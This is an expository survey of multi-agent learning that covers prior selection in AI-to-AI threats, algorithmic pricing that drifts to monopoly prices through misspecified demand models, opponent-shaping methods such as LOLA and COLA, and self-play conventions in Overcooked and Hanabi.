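Real developers have a similar problem even without oracles. Suppose agents A and B repeatedly compete for a resource. When A gets it, A earns 5 and B loses 1. When B gets it, B earns 2 and A loses 1.5. If both insist on having it, the conflict harms both.

One developer may train its agents to take turns, which gives A an average of 1.75 and B 0.5. Another may train its agents to equalise payoffs, with B getting the resource in 12 of every 19 rounds and each side averaging about 0.9. Either arrangement can be an equilibrium if agents punish departures from it, and game theorists call the choice between them the equilibrium selection problem. When agents from the two developers meet, they will sometimes claim the same round, and each will treat the other's claim as a violation to punish. This can happen even if both agents predicted their training partners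 perfectly.

Agents may also disagree because they start with different priors. Shared experience removes this kind of disagreement if it is informative enough. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2001) gives an example in which two players can each take a safe 0.75 or bet on whether a third player will go left or right. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The third player goes each way with equal probability, depending on a signal that only it can see. One bettor thinks left has a probability of 0.9 and the other thinks the same of right, so they bet on opposite sides. Each expects to earn 0.9 but averages only 0.5. They soon learn that the odds are even and switch to the safe option if they can watch the third player's moves, but they can go on disagreeing forever if they observe nothing.

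Dekel and colleagues conclude that learning rarely justifies a Nash equilibrium between players with different priors, because the observations that teach players about each other's strategies also tend to align their other beliefs. This is reassuring for frequent encounters but helps little with rare, high-stakes ones, where agents may have to act before they have any shared experience of such encounters.

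### A threat that neither side expected to end badly

Threats show how dangerous such a disagreement can be. Suppose one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and says it will do serious damage if the Target refuses. The Threatener may be able to commit to carrying out the threat. If it can't, it is bluffing and will back down. Suppose also that a bluffer would make the same demand, so the Target learns nothing from the demand about which kind of Threatener it faces.

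The Target loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if the Threatener carries out the threat. If the Target assigns probability p to the Threatener being committed, it expects to lose 100p by refusing. It should therefore give in only if p is above 0.2.

The Target's actual credence (its degree of belief) is 0.1, perhaps because its developer trained it on records in which one such threat in ten was real. It expects to lose 10 by refusing, so it will refuse. The Threatener's developer used different records, in which three in ten were real, and the Threatener assumes the Target has learned the same figure. It thinks the Target expects to lose 30 by refusing and will therefore give in, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The Target refuses, and the Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

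Here is what happens at other credences when the Threatener is able to commit:

| Target's credence | Threatener's estimate of that credence | Outcome | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The Threatener expects a refusal and does not commit | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The Threatener commits and the Target gives in | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | The Threatener commits, the Target refuses, and the threat is carried out | 100 |
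| 0.3 | 0.1 | The Threatener does not commit, although the threat would have worked | 0 |

Both agents may have updated correctly on the evidence they had. The damage occurs only when the Target's credence is below 0.2 and the Threatener's estimate of it is above 0.2. A larger disagreement, such as 0.3 against 0.9, does no damage of this kind if both values are on the same side of 0.2.

The Threatener does not need to be certain about the Target, either. Suppose it gains 20 if the Target gives in and loses 50 if it has to carry out the threat. It then expects to gain from committing if it thinks the probability that the Target will give in is above 50/70, or about 0.71.

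Testing the Target alone would not reveal the danger, because the same Target, with a credence of 0.1, loses nothing to a Threatener that estimates the Target's credence correctly and loses 100 to one that does not. A developer therefore needs to know how its own system behaves and how the agents it will meet form their beliefs.

### Agreeing on priors in advance

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems call this the prior selection problem. Many priors may be reasonable, and a developer can choose one without knowing what other developers have chosen. If the Threatener and the Target used the same credence, and both knew it, no threat would be carried out, because the Threatener would not commit at 0.1 and the Target would give in at 0.3.

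Developers could try to arrange this by coordinating the whole design of their agents, but that is a lot to ask of competitors. They could instead agree only on how agents will form credences in the highest-stakes encounters, such as those that might escalate into destructive conflict, and leave everything else to each developer.

Averaging the agents' reported credences would not work well, because each agent has a reason to misreport. The Target wants to look unafraid, so it would report 0. The Threatener wants the agreed figure to be high, so it would report 1. The average would be 0.5 regardless of what either agent believed.

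The developers could instead agree on a formula for scoring how well a credence fits the evidence both agents have seen, and have both adopt the credence that fits best. Suppose both have records of 50 refused threats, of which 4 were carried out. Under standard scoring formulas, the best-fitting credence is 4/50, or 0.08, so the Threatener would know that the Target would refuse. But the developers would also have to agree on which cases to count. If 3 of the 4 threats carried out were among the ten most recent cases, a rule that used only those ten would give a credence of 0.3, and the Target would pay.

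So the choice of rule affects who gains. An agreed credence of 0.3 prevents the destruction but makes extortion work, and the Target's developer would have good reason to argue for a lower figure. The developers may still prefer an imperfect agreement to none, since both lose if the Threatener carries out its threat. The agents would also need a way to decide when the rule applies. A Threatener that doubts its estimate of the Target has a reason to use the rule, but a confident one may not bother.

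Developers who can coordinate this closely may still have reasons to build separate agents, even though a single agent acting for both would have one prior and nobody to threaten. They may be able to agree on a procedure for a few dangerous situations but not on a shared system. A single agent would also concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

A more basic objection is that the prior selection problem is only one case of the wider problem of an agent not knowing whom it is dealing with. On this view, framing the problem in terms of priors and equilibria adds little and may encourage solutions that work only for ideal agents. An agent with an accurate, well-defined belief about its partner would have no difficulty. But it is hard for both agents to have such beliefs at once, because each agent's beliefs would have to cover the other's beliefs about it, and so on without end.

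Game theory usually stops this regress by assuming a common prior, which leaves open which prior to choose. If the agents share a list of possible worlds, each specifying what every agent has seen and remembers, then all their nested beliefs are well defined, even if they assign different probabilities to those worlds. A shared list does not make the beliefs agree, so the Threatener and the Target could have one and still hold the credences that led to disaster.

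Defenders of the formal approach accept that choosing priors is part of the wider problem, but they think the formal version is useful because it shows that careful Bayesian reasoning does not eliminate the problem. They would also distrust any method that fails even between ideal agents, since real agents will make additional mistakes.

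## What happens when pricing algorithms leave competitors out of their models?

Many sellers use software that estimates how many customers they would lose by raising a price, based on their own past prices and sales. It then picks the price with the highest estimated profit. If the estimate ignores competitors' prices, the seller's model is misspecified. The software may still find the competitive price, or it may lead every seller to the price a monopolist would charge, without any agreement among them.

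Sellers have practical reasons to leave competitors out of their models. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) points out that an Amazon seller may compete with sellers on other sites and with local shops, so it can't easily track every rival's price. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) cites a 2016 estimate that only 2.4% of the Amazon sellers studied ran pricing algorithms that considered competitors' prices.

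### A duopoly with one variable missing

Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells

$$\text{sales} = 12 - 2 \times \text{own price} + \text{rival's price}.$$

Firm 1's profit, p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂), is highest at p₁ = (12 + p₂)/4. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms respond this way, and each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32. If they chose a single price together, each would sell 12 minus that price. The best joint price is therefore 6, at which each sells 6 units and earns 36.

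Now suppose each firm fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two firms' average prices in the data. Let r be the amount by which p₂ tended to be higher when p₁ was higher by 1 (the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of p₁). With enough data, firm 1's fitted line is

$$\text{sales} = (12 + m_2 - r\,m_1) - (2 - r)\,p_1.$$

A price rise of 1 really loses two customers. But if the rival's price tends to rise by r at the same time, r customers come over from the rival, and firm 1 concludes that its own price rise loses only 2 − r. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The price that maximises firm 1's estimated profit is

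$$p_1 = \frac{12 + m_2 - r\,m_1}{2(2 - r)}.$$

If both firms have the same r and re-estimate until the price they choose equals their average price p, this reduces to p = 12/(3 − r).

| r | Customers each firm thinks it loses by charging 1 more | Long-run price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 34.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 |

If the firms experiment independently, r is 0. Suppose both start with prices scattered around 5. Each fits the line 17 − 2p and moves to 4.25. After new experiments around 4.25, each fits 16.25 − 2p and moves to about 4.06. Further rounds bring both prices to 4. Leaving out the rival's price does no lasting harm, because each firm measures the effect of its own price correctly and the fitted intercept accounts for the rival's average price.

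If their experiments move together, r is 1. Both firms then fit the line 12 − p and go straight to a price of 6, where each sells the 6 units it predicted. A firm that cut its price to 4.5 on its own would earn 40.5, but its model predicts only 33.75, so it never tries. Each firm best-responds to the best-fitting line its model allows, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The line is wrong only about what happens when one firm changes its price alone, which never occurs in the data.

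In the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) derive the same two outcomes for general linear demand. They warn that the explanation is incomplete, because past prices determine r and the algorithms chose those prices. Much of the later research is about which value of r the algorithms will produce.

### From chosen histories to synchronised experiments

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt studied this kind of pricing in 2015. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary of the paper, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if each firm knows how strongly its own price affects its sales and estimates only the intercept. If each firm instead knows the intercept and estimates only the slope, prices converge to the joint monopoly price. In the duopoly above, two firms that know the intercept is 12 and charge the same price p each sell 12 − p. Each infers that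 raising its price by 1 would lose it one customer, and the best price on that assumption is 6.

If the firms know neither, the result depends on their starting prices. In the duopoly, the formula allows any common price from 3 (at r = −1) to 6. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) note in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the 2015 paper proved this by constructing a short, noise-free price history for each target price. The proof shows which prices can last, but not which ones firms are likely to reach.

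Hansen and colleagues had two firms set prices with an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which determines when to experiment. For each possible price, it adds the average profit so far to a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried, then charges the price with the highest total. Each firm chose among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00, in a market with a Nash price of $0.40 and a joint monopoly price of $0.80. After two million periods, the firms charged prices statistically indistinguishable from $0.40 when their profits were very noisy, and from $0.80 when there was little noise. With little noise, two identical algorithms learn much the same things and end up trying similar prices at the same time. Noise disrupts this pattern, so in this setting customers pay more when experiments are more informative.

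The same thing can happen without any estimate of demand. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no information that another player exists. Each program records only its own moves and payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two programs whose moves always match get 3 when they cooperate and 1 when they defect, so both learn that cooperating has the higher payoff. If their moves match in a share s of rounds, and s is the same for both moves, cooperation averages 3s and defection 5 − 4s, so cooperation has the higher average when s is more than 5/7.

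Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical programs without randomness always end up cooperating, while programs that permanently keep some randomness never cooperate in the long run. If the randomness fades, either outcome is possible.

Real competitors may not use identical programs. In the simulations in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026), high prices lasted only when a few sellers all used the same version of UCB or of Q-learning, another learning method. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly reached the Nash level. The tendency of UCB to keep prices high was also much weaker with more than three sellers.

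### Must the firms' experiments be correlated?

Several recent papers also study firms that fit a demand line. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) derive a stability condition under which two such firms converge to the competitive equilibrium. They also show that prices can end up higher if the firms' experiments are correlated or if one algorithm responds faster than the other.

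Light and Wang allow any number of sellers, each of which may see only some rivals' prices. A seller runs a batch of small experiments around its current price, fits a line to the results, and moves part of the way towards the price that looks best. Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller acts as if its rivals would change their prices by some amount when it changes its own. In the duopoly, that amount is r, so a firm with r = 0.5 prices exactly as if it believed its rival would match half of any increase, although its software contains no belief about the rival.

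If the experiments are independent, or if sellers see every rival's price, Light and Wang's sellers reach the Nash equilibrium. The mean squared price error shrinks roughly with the square root of time, so it halves when the time increases about fourfold. But Light and Wang give reasons why real experiments might coincide. Amazon limits how often software can request data and update prices, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches. Many sellers use the same pricing service, and many change their prices at once for events such as Black Friday.

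Correlated experiments can also push prices below the Nash level. Suppose two small sellers, A and B, both track a large seller's price but not each other's. Each small seller's price experiments have a correlation of 0.8 with the large seller's and 0.5 with the other small seller's, and all three sellers' experiments are equally large. With the large seller's price held fixed, B's price tends to fall by about 0.39 when A's rises by 1, and vice versa. Each small seller therefore blames its own price rise for customers it lost to the other's price cut, so it overestimates how many customers a price rise loses and charges too little.

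Baek and colleagues show that high prices can arise even when firms experiment independently. In their model, the firms charge independent random prices during an opening phase, then stop experimenting. Each period after that, every firm refits its line to its whole history and charges the price that looks best.

Suppose both firms in the duopoly start with prices averaging 3. Each sells 9 units on average and correctly estimates that charging 1 more loses 2 units, so each fits the line 15 − 2p and raises its price to 3.75. Each now sells 8.25 units, so it has lost only 0.75 units after raising its price by 0.75. When each firm adds this result to its data, its fitted line becomes flatter and it raises its price again. If the opening experiments were small and the firms continue for long enough, both prices approach 6.

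If the opening prices average 5, both firms first cut to 4.25. Sales rise only from 7 to 7.75, so each firm concludes that price cuts attract few customers and raises its price back to about 5. Prices stay there because the firms learn nothing new once prices stop changing.

Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the Nash level if each firm's opening average price is above its best response to the other's, or if each is below it. Opening averages of 5 and 4.5 meet this condition, but 5 and 3.5 do not. With this duopoly's demand, the condition holds at least 37.5% of the time if each firm picks its opening average at random from the same range around the Nash price.

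In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) let firms keep experimenting independently while random shocks affect demand. If the experiments shrink over time, average prices settle at a level that differs from run to run. In simulations where two firms reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one firm experimented much more than the other, average prices clustered tightly around the Nash level. If the experiments never shrink, both firms converge to the Nash price.

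Wu and Zeevi's proof of convergence requires the experiments to be large relative to the effect of the omitted prices. Their simulations fell short of this by a factor of ten to a hundred and still converged, so the evidence for convergence with smaller experiments is mainly numerical.

| Source | Experiments | Data each firm uses | Long-run price in the duopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and Wang | Independent and continuing | Latest batch | 4 |
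| Light and Wang | Moving together and continuing | Latest batch | 6 |
| Baek and colleagues | Independent and small, then none | Whole history | About 5 after opening at 5, about 6 after opening at 3 |
| Wu and Zeevi | Independent and shrinking | Whole history | Varies from run to run |
| Wu and Zeevi | Independent and constant in size | Whole history | 4 |

These results are compatible because the same formula applies in every case and only r differs. Firms that learn from the same market tend to change their prices in the same direction, which raises r if those changes remain in the data. Light and Wang's sellers fit only the latest batch of data, which excludes earlier joint price changes. Wu and Zeevi's constant experiments keep adding independent variation, which eventually outweighs any joint changes. In Baek and colleagues' model, the independent variation stops after the opening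 phase, so joint changes can eventually dominate the data.

The papers disagree about whether real firms would keep experimenting. Wu and Zeevi argue that they would, because a firm that varies its price much more than its rivals learns its true demand and can respond well to them, while the rivals generally cannot. Each firm therefore has a reason to experiment more than the others. In the duopoly, a firm that randomly moves its price 0.5 above or below 4 earns 31.5 points per period instead of 32. A firm that includes its rivals' prices in its model can learn with smaller and smaller experiments and earns 32 in the long run, so Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller should include them.

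This argument assumes that a firm can tell that it needs to experiment more. A firm that charges 6 when its rival does too sells as much as its model predicts, and the model doesn't include a rival that might be learning faster. The firm may well stop experimenting, as the firms do in the account by Baek and colleagues. But one firm that models its rival is enough to disrupt the high price, because it would see that charging 4.5 against a price of 6 earns 40.5.

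### Learned punishment

Earlier research on algorithmic pricing focused on a different mechanism. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated firms using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the long-run value of each action in each situation. The firms could see each other's past prices, and their algorithms learned to punish price cuts. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the researchers detected this by forcing one firm to deviate and watching the other retaliate.

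The same test should give a different result in the duopoly. Suppose both firms charge 6 because their price experiments move together. Someone then makes firm 1 lower its average price to 4.5 while the experiments stay in step. Firm 2 loses customers and treats this as weaker demand. After re-estimating, it settles at 5.5, well above its true best response of about 4.1. Firm 1's profit rises from 36 to 38.25, so the price cut remains profitable. Under an effective punishment strategy, retaliation would make the cut unprofitable.

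Firms that punish must also notice a rival's price cut, whereas the firms in the duopoly overcharge because their models leave out rival prices. But the type of algorithm is not enough to identify which mechanism is at work. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can also sustain high prices without punishment.

### Theory, simulation and market data

Nearly all the evidence for the missing-competitor mechanism comes from theory and simulation. The most realistic test is Baek and colleagues' simulation of the rental market in central Boston, with 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households. Each rental acted as a separate firm that ignored the others. After 50 periods of independent experiments and 450 of ordinary pricing, the median rent was above the Nash level for most of the opening prices tested. The tenth percentile was also above it unless the rentals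 had opened close to the Nash level. In other runs, rents rose within five periods of the end of the experiments.

The Boston data made the simulated demand realistic, but Baek and colleagues assumed that the observed rents were the Nash prices and chose each rental's costs to fit. The simulation therefore shows what such software could do in a market like Boston's, but it does not test whether the software has already pushed real rents too high.

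Hansen and colleagues reanalysed Amazon price data and argue that the correlations they found are consistent with their simulations. This is weak support, since shared costs or seasonal demand would also make prices move together.

The clearest market evidence concerns German petrol stations. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that margins rose by 28% in local duopolies where both stations adopted pricing software, but did not change in local monopolies. This suggests that the software affected competition and did not just improve estimates of demand, which would have helped monopolists too. But the finding does not identify the mechanism, because petrol stations display their prices and the software could have tracked competitors and punished price cuts.

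### Is this collusion?

Economists disagree about whether to call such prices collusive when no firm models another. Joseph Harrington reserves the word for strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. By this definition, the firms in the duopoly are not colluding. Wu and Zeevi similarly describe high prices among firms that ignore each other as "failures to learn". But Abada and colleagues (2024), quoted by Bichler and colleagues, argue that high prices harm customers whatever strategy or learning algorithm produced them.

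Harrington's definition describes the firms' conduct more accurately, and it separates two problems that need different remedies. It is also closer to US law, which requires an agreement for collusion. In one case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement. Courts can also consider circumstantial evidence, such as attempts to communicate or behaviour that makes sense only if firms act together. Douglas and colleagues note that such evidence is absent when each program simply learns from its own results.

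A regulator that applied only this definition would not protect customers from the missing-competitor mechanism, and firms might exploit the gap. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly gain from being "willfully misspecified". A firm could choose software that ignores rivals because it expects higher prices, and its records would show only an ordinary demand estimate. The firm's intentions would matter in that case, as they would if it used an algorithm built to reach the joint monopoly price, like the one in *Learning to collude in a pricing duopoly*.

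A regulator focused on harm could act against high prices directly, but it would need to know the competitive price, which depends on the demand curve the firms have misjudged. Firms would also find it hard to tell whether they were complying.

Either kind of regulator could restrict the design of pricing software, but a rule that prevents one mechanism may encourage the other. Some economists have proposed banning algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. A ban would make punishment harder, but it would also force firms to leave out those prices, which correct their demand estimates. A rule against competitors sharing software would remove one source of correlated experiments, but not the correlation that Baek and colleagues find among independent firms.

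Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, suggests basing regulation on regret, the difference between what an algorithm earned and what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. When both firms charge 6, each has a regret of 4.5 points per period, because it could have earned 40.5 instead of 36 by charging 4.5 while its rival stayed at 6. A regulator could therefore limit regret without having to prove an agreement or a threat.

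But to measure regret, an auditor would have to estimate what each firm would have earned at other prices. If the two firms' prices always moved together, the auditor could not separate the effect of one price from the effect of the other, even with both firms' complete records. The auditor would have to make one firm change its price while the other kept its price fixed.

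## What goes wrong when an agent is trained against the wrong model of others?

Training can give an agent a belief about others that its designers never specified. The agent learns actions that work well with the opponents or partners it trains with, so it later behaves as though all others will be like them. The pricing algorithms behaved as though they had no competitors. Other training methods assume that opponents have stopped learning, that opponents learn in one simple way, or that partners are copies of the agent itself.

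### Treating other learners as fixed

Gradient ascent improves a single agent's policy through many small changes, each in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Under mild conditions, it reaches a policy that no small change can improve. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) explains that this guarantee fails when several agents learn at once, because each agent's payoff also depends on policies that the others are changing. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. A naive learner treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment.

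In one example, the first player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the second chooses y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose they start at x = 1 and y = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The second player raises y to 0.1. In response, the first player lowers x to 0.99 while the second raises y again, to 0.2. Each step would help the player who takes it if the other kept their number fixed. But together the steps make the players spiral outward from the equilibrium, and after a thousand steps they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started.

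Naive learners also do badly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Pairs of naive learners ended up with about −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection.

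If both players begin by cooperating half the time, whatever happened before, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 per round and doesn't lower it later, since the other player doesn't react. Both therefore learn to defect. Playing tit-for-tat would have made cooperation worthwhile for the other player, but a naive learner doesn't consider how its policy affects what the other player learns.

These learners knew each other's current policies exactly, so their only error was to assume that those policies would stay the same, even though they had changed throughout training. A learner that had considered that the other player's policy might change would soon have accepted that it did, but naive learning leaves out this possibility. The belief was rational only in that it followed from the learner's restricted model.

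### Anticipating an opponent's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one naive learning step and adjusts its own policy to influence that step, an approach known as opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the effect of small changes in θ₁, and ∇₂ for the effect of small changes in θ₂. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will change θ₂ by η∇₂V₂, where η is agent 2's assumed learning rate. If δ is agent 1's own rate, its update is

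$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2.$$

The first term is the naive update. The second is the product of how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy and how much agent 1 can alter agent 2's next policy change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this term favours answering defection with defection, because the opponent then learns that it does better by cooperating.

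Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also paired agents that made different assumptions about each other:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's payoff per round | Agent 2's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Both agents earn the most in the third row, even though LOLA's assumption is false there and true in the second. A second-order agent assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, which is true in the last row, but it earns less than it would have by using ordinary LOLA with its false assumption. As with the firm that had an illusion of control, an agent with a false model can earn a high payoff in a particular game.

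These agents could read each other's policies directly. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that could read the opponent's policy collected their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate the policy from the opponent's behaviour.

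### When both agents expect the other to give way

Letcher and colleagues found a game in which LOLA's false assumption harms both players. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. Each wants to pedal forwards, but the bicycle moves properly only if the forces roughly cancel. The first rider's loss is (x + y)² − 2x, and the second's is (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of 0.

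With a learning rate of 0.1, two LOLA riders settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Each predicts that if it pedals one unit harder, the other will ease off by 0.2 units. Each therefore underestimates how much pedalling harder will add to its loss, so both do it. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

At this point, each rider predicts that the other will reduce its force by about 0.067 in the next step, but neither ever does. Unlike the entrant that stayed out of a market and never saw anything that contradicted its belief, a LOLA rider makes a prediction that fails at every step, but LOLA never compares its predictions with what happens.

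Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), reduces the shaping term when it would pull the agents away from a stable outcome. SOS brought the average loss in the tandem game back to 0 and did as well as LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It still assumes a naive opponent, so it limits the damage from that false belief but doesn't correct it.

### Correct predictions do not remove the problem

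An agent could assume that its opponent also uses LOLA. But then the opponent should make the same assumption, and so on, as in level-k reasoning. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this process may never converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the size of the update roughly doubles with each extra level.

They instead look for a pair of update rules, f₁ and f₂, that are correct about each other:

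$$f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) = -\alpha\,\nabla_1 L_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2 + f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

$$f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2) = -\alpha\,\nabla_2 L_2\big(\theta_1 + f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2),\;\theta_2\big)$$

L₁ and L₂ are the agents' losses, and α is the learning rate. Each agent's update responds to the update the other will actually make. Consistent LOLA (COLA) trains neural networks to satisfy both equations as closely as possible. Willi and colleagues found that COLA converged over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. In a version of the ultimatum game, COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split at a high learning rate, although every method reached the unfair split at low learning rates.

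Researchers had suspected that LOLA's arrogance came from its false assumption about the opponent. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can be arrogant too. On the tandem with a rate of 0.1, the equations have a symmetric solution in which the riders settle at a combined force of about 1.17 and an average loss of 0.2, which is better than LOLA's 4/9 but worse than the naive learners' 0. Each rider correctly predicts that the other will hold steady and that the other would ease off a little if pushed, so both keep pushing. Even with correct beliefs, two agents can still try to commit to a tough position at the same time.

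COLA also requires knowledge of the opponent's payoffs and policy, and it assumes that both sides use consistent rules. Among later methods, *LOQA* (2024) instead assumes that the opponent learns by Q-learning, and Model-Free Opponent Shaping, according to Willi and colleagues, makes no assumption about how the opponent learns.

### Self-play in a shared kitchen

In self-play, the agent's only training partner is a copy of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents trained this way could work with people. The experiments used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. The five kitchen layouts posed different problems, such as a narrow space where the cooks easily collided.

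Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two sets. From one set they built a simple imitation of human players to train agents with, and from the other they built a second imitation, the "proxy human", to test agents with. They first compared how self-play agents and agents trained with the first imitation played with the proxy. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people. The agents trained with the first imitation did much better.

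Sixty people then played with the agents. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agents (p = 0.01), though the difference was smaller than in simulation. This result excludes 41 games, mostly ones where the person barely tried or deliberately got in the agent's way. With those games included, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

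People may also have hidden some of the self-play agents' errors by adapting to them. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People learned to keep clear, and the team's score then improved even though the agent's implicit belief about its partner was just as wrong.

Carroll and colleagues measured each agent's belief about its human partner by using the agent's own policy to predict what the person would do, since a self-play agent in effect expects a partner like itself. The predictions were so often confidently wrong that the researchers had to raise any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 to keep the error scores from becoming too large to compute.

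### A weaker partner or a different convention

A self-play agent can do badly with a new partner because the partner is less skilled than it expects, or because the partner is equally skilled but has different habits.

Carroll and colleagues partly separated the causes by training a "gold standard" agent with the proxy human. This agent had accurate expectations of its partner, but the pair still scored less than two self-play agents did together. That difference reflects the proxy's lower skill, which accurate expectations could not fix. The self-play agent scored lower still with the same proxy, and this further loss came from its wrong expectations.

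Some of those wrong expectations were about skill. An agent that planned ahead for both cooks expected its partner to move optimally, and it lost much of its score because people moved far more slowly. Others were about conventions, which are choices that work only if both partners make them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a self-play agent usually expected its partner to go in one particular direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

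Cross-play is a cleaner test of conventions. It pairs agents trained separately by the same method from different random starting points. The agents should be about equally skilled, so if each does well with a copy of itself but they do badly together, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports this pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. One agent may learn that a certain hint means "play this card now", while another learns that the same hint calls for caution. When Mirakhor trained agents on recorded games, their scores stayed high with familiar partners but dropped sharply in cross-play, where they were paired with unfamiliar ones. Mirakhor calls this "convention lock-in".

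It may not have been entirely rational for these agents to expect a partner like themselves, at least in skill. A self-play agent has met weak partners, because its copies played badly early in training. But the agent was just as weak at the time, and later training adapted it to stronger copies. Its final policy is therefore suited to its recent partners and makes little use of older evidence that would have been useful with a beginner.

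The agent's mistaken beliefs about conventions are easier to justify. If every partner in training went clockwise, the agent is right to be nearly certain that those partners will do so, and it has no evidence that others will differ. The designer, however, can see that both directions work equally well and that another training run could have settled on either. For a partner from an unknown run, a probability of going clockwise near one half would be more reasonable.

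A wrong model of others is harder to justify when the agent was trained on recordings that contain several conventions. Mirakhor's method, BEACON, sorts recorded games into groups with similar behaviour, and it favoured four groups for one set of Hanabi games. If these groups reflect different conventions, an agent that learned only one convention from those games ignored variety in its own data.

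### Training with more varied partners

BEACON trains a specialist agent on each group of recorded games, then trains another agent to work well with all the specialists. During further training, it also simulates how different specialists might continue from the current position, so the agent sees more kinds of behaviour without playing more real games. Mirakhor reports the best cross-play results to date in two- and three-player Hanabi. BEACON used fewer than 6 billion steps of play, while leading alternatives needed 20 billion or more. In a preliminary test with people, it did about as well as a strong version of off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

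Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent in many *Overcooked* kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, credit a 2025 study by Jha and colleagues with showing that this helps self-play agents work with people. But training in varied settings does not always prevent conventions. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners.

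Zhang and colleagues therefore vary both. They first train several self-play agents across many kitchens and save versions from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to work with all of these partners. It also learns to predict what will happen next in the kitchen, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored higher than the five other methods tested, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

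The agent seems to learn more about skill than about conventions. The researchers could tell better than chance from its internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because it could rely on the partner to add another. With a beginner, it used a different pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent tracks a partner's broad skill level, not what that partner intends.

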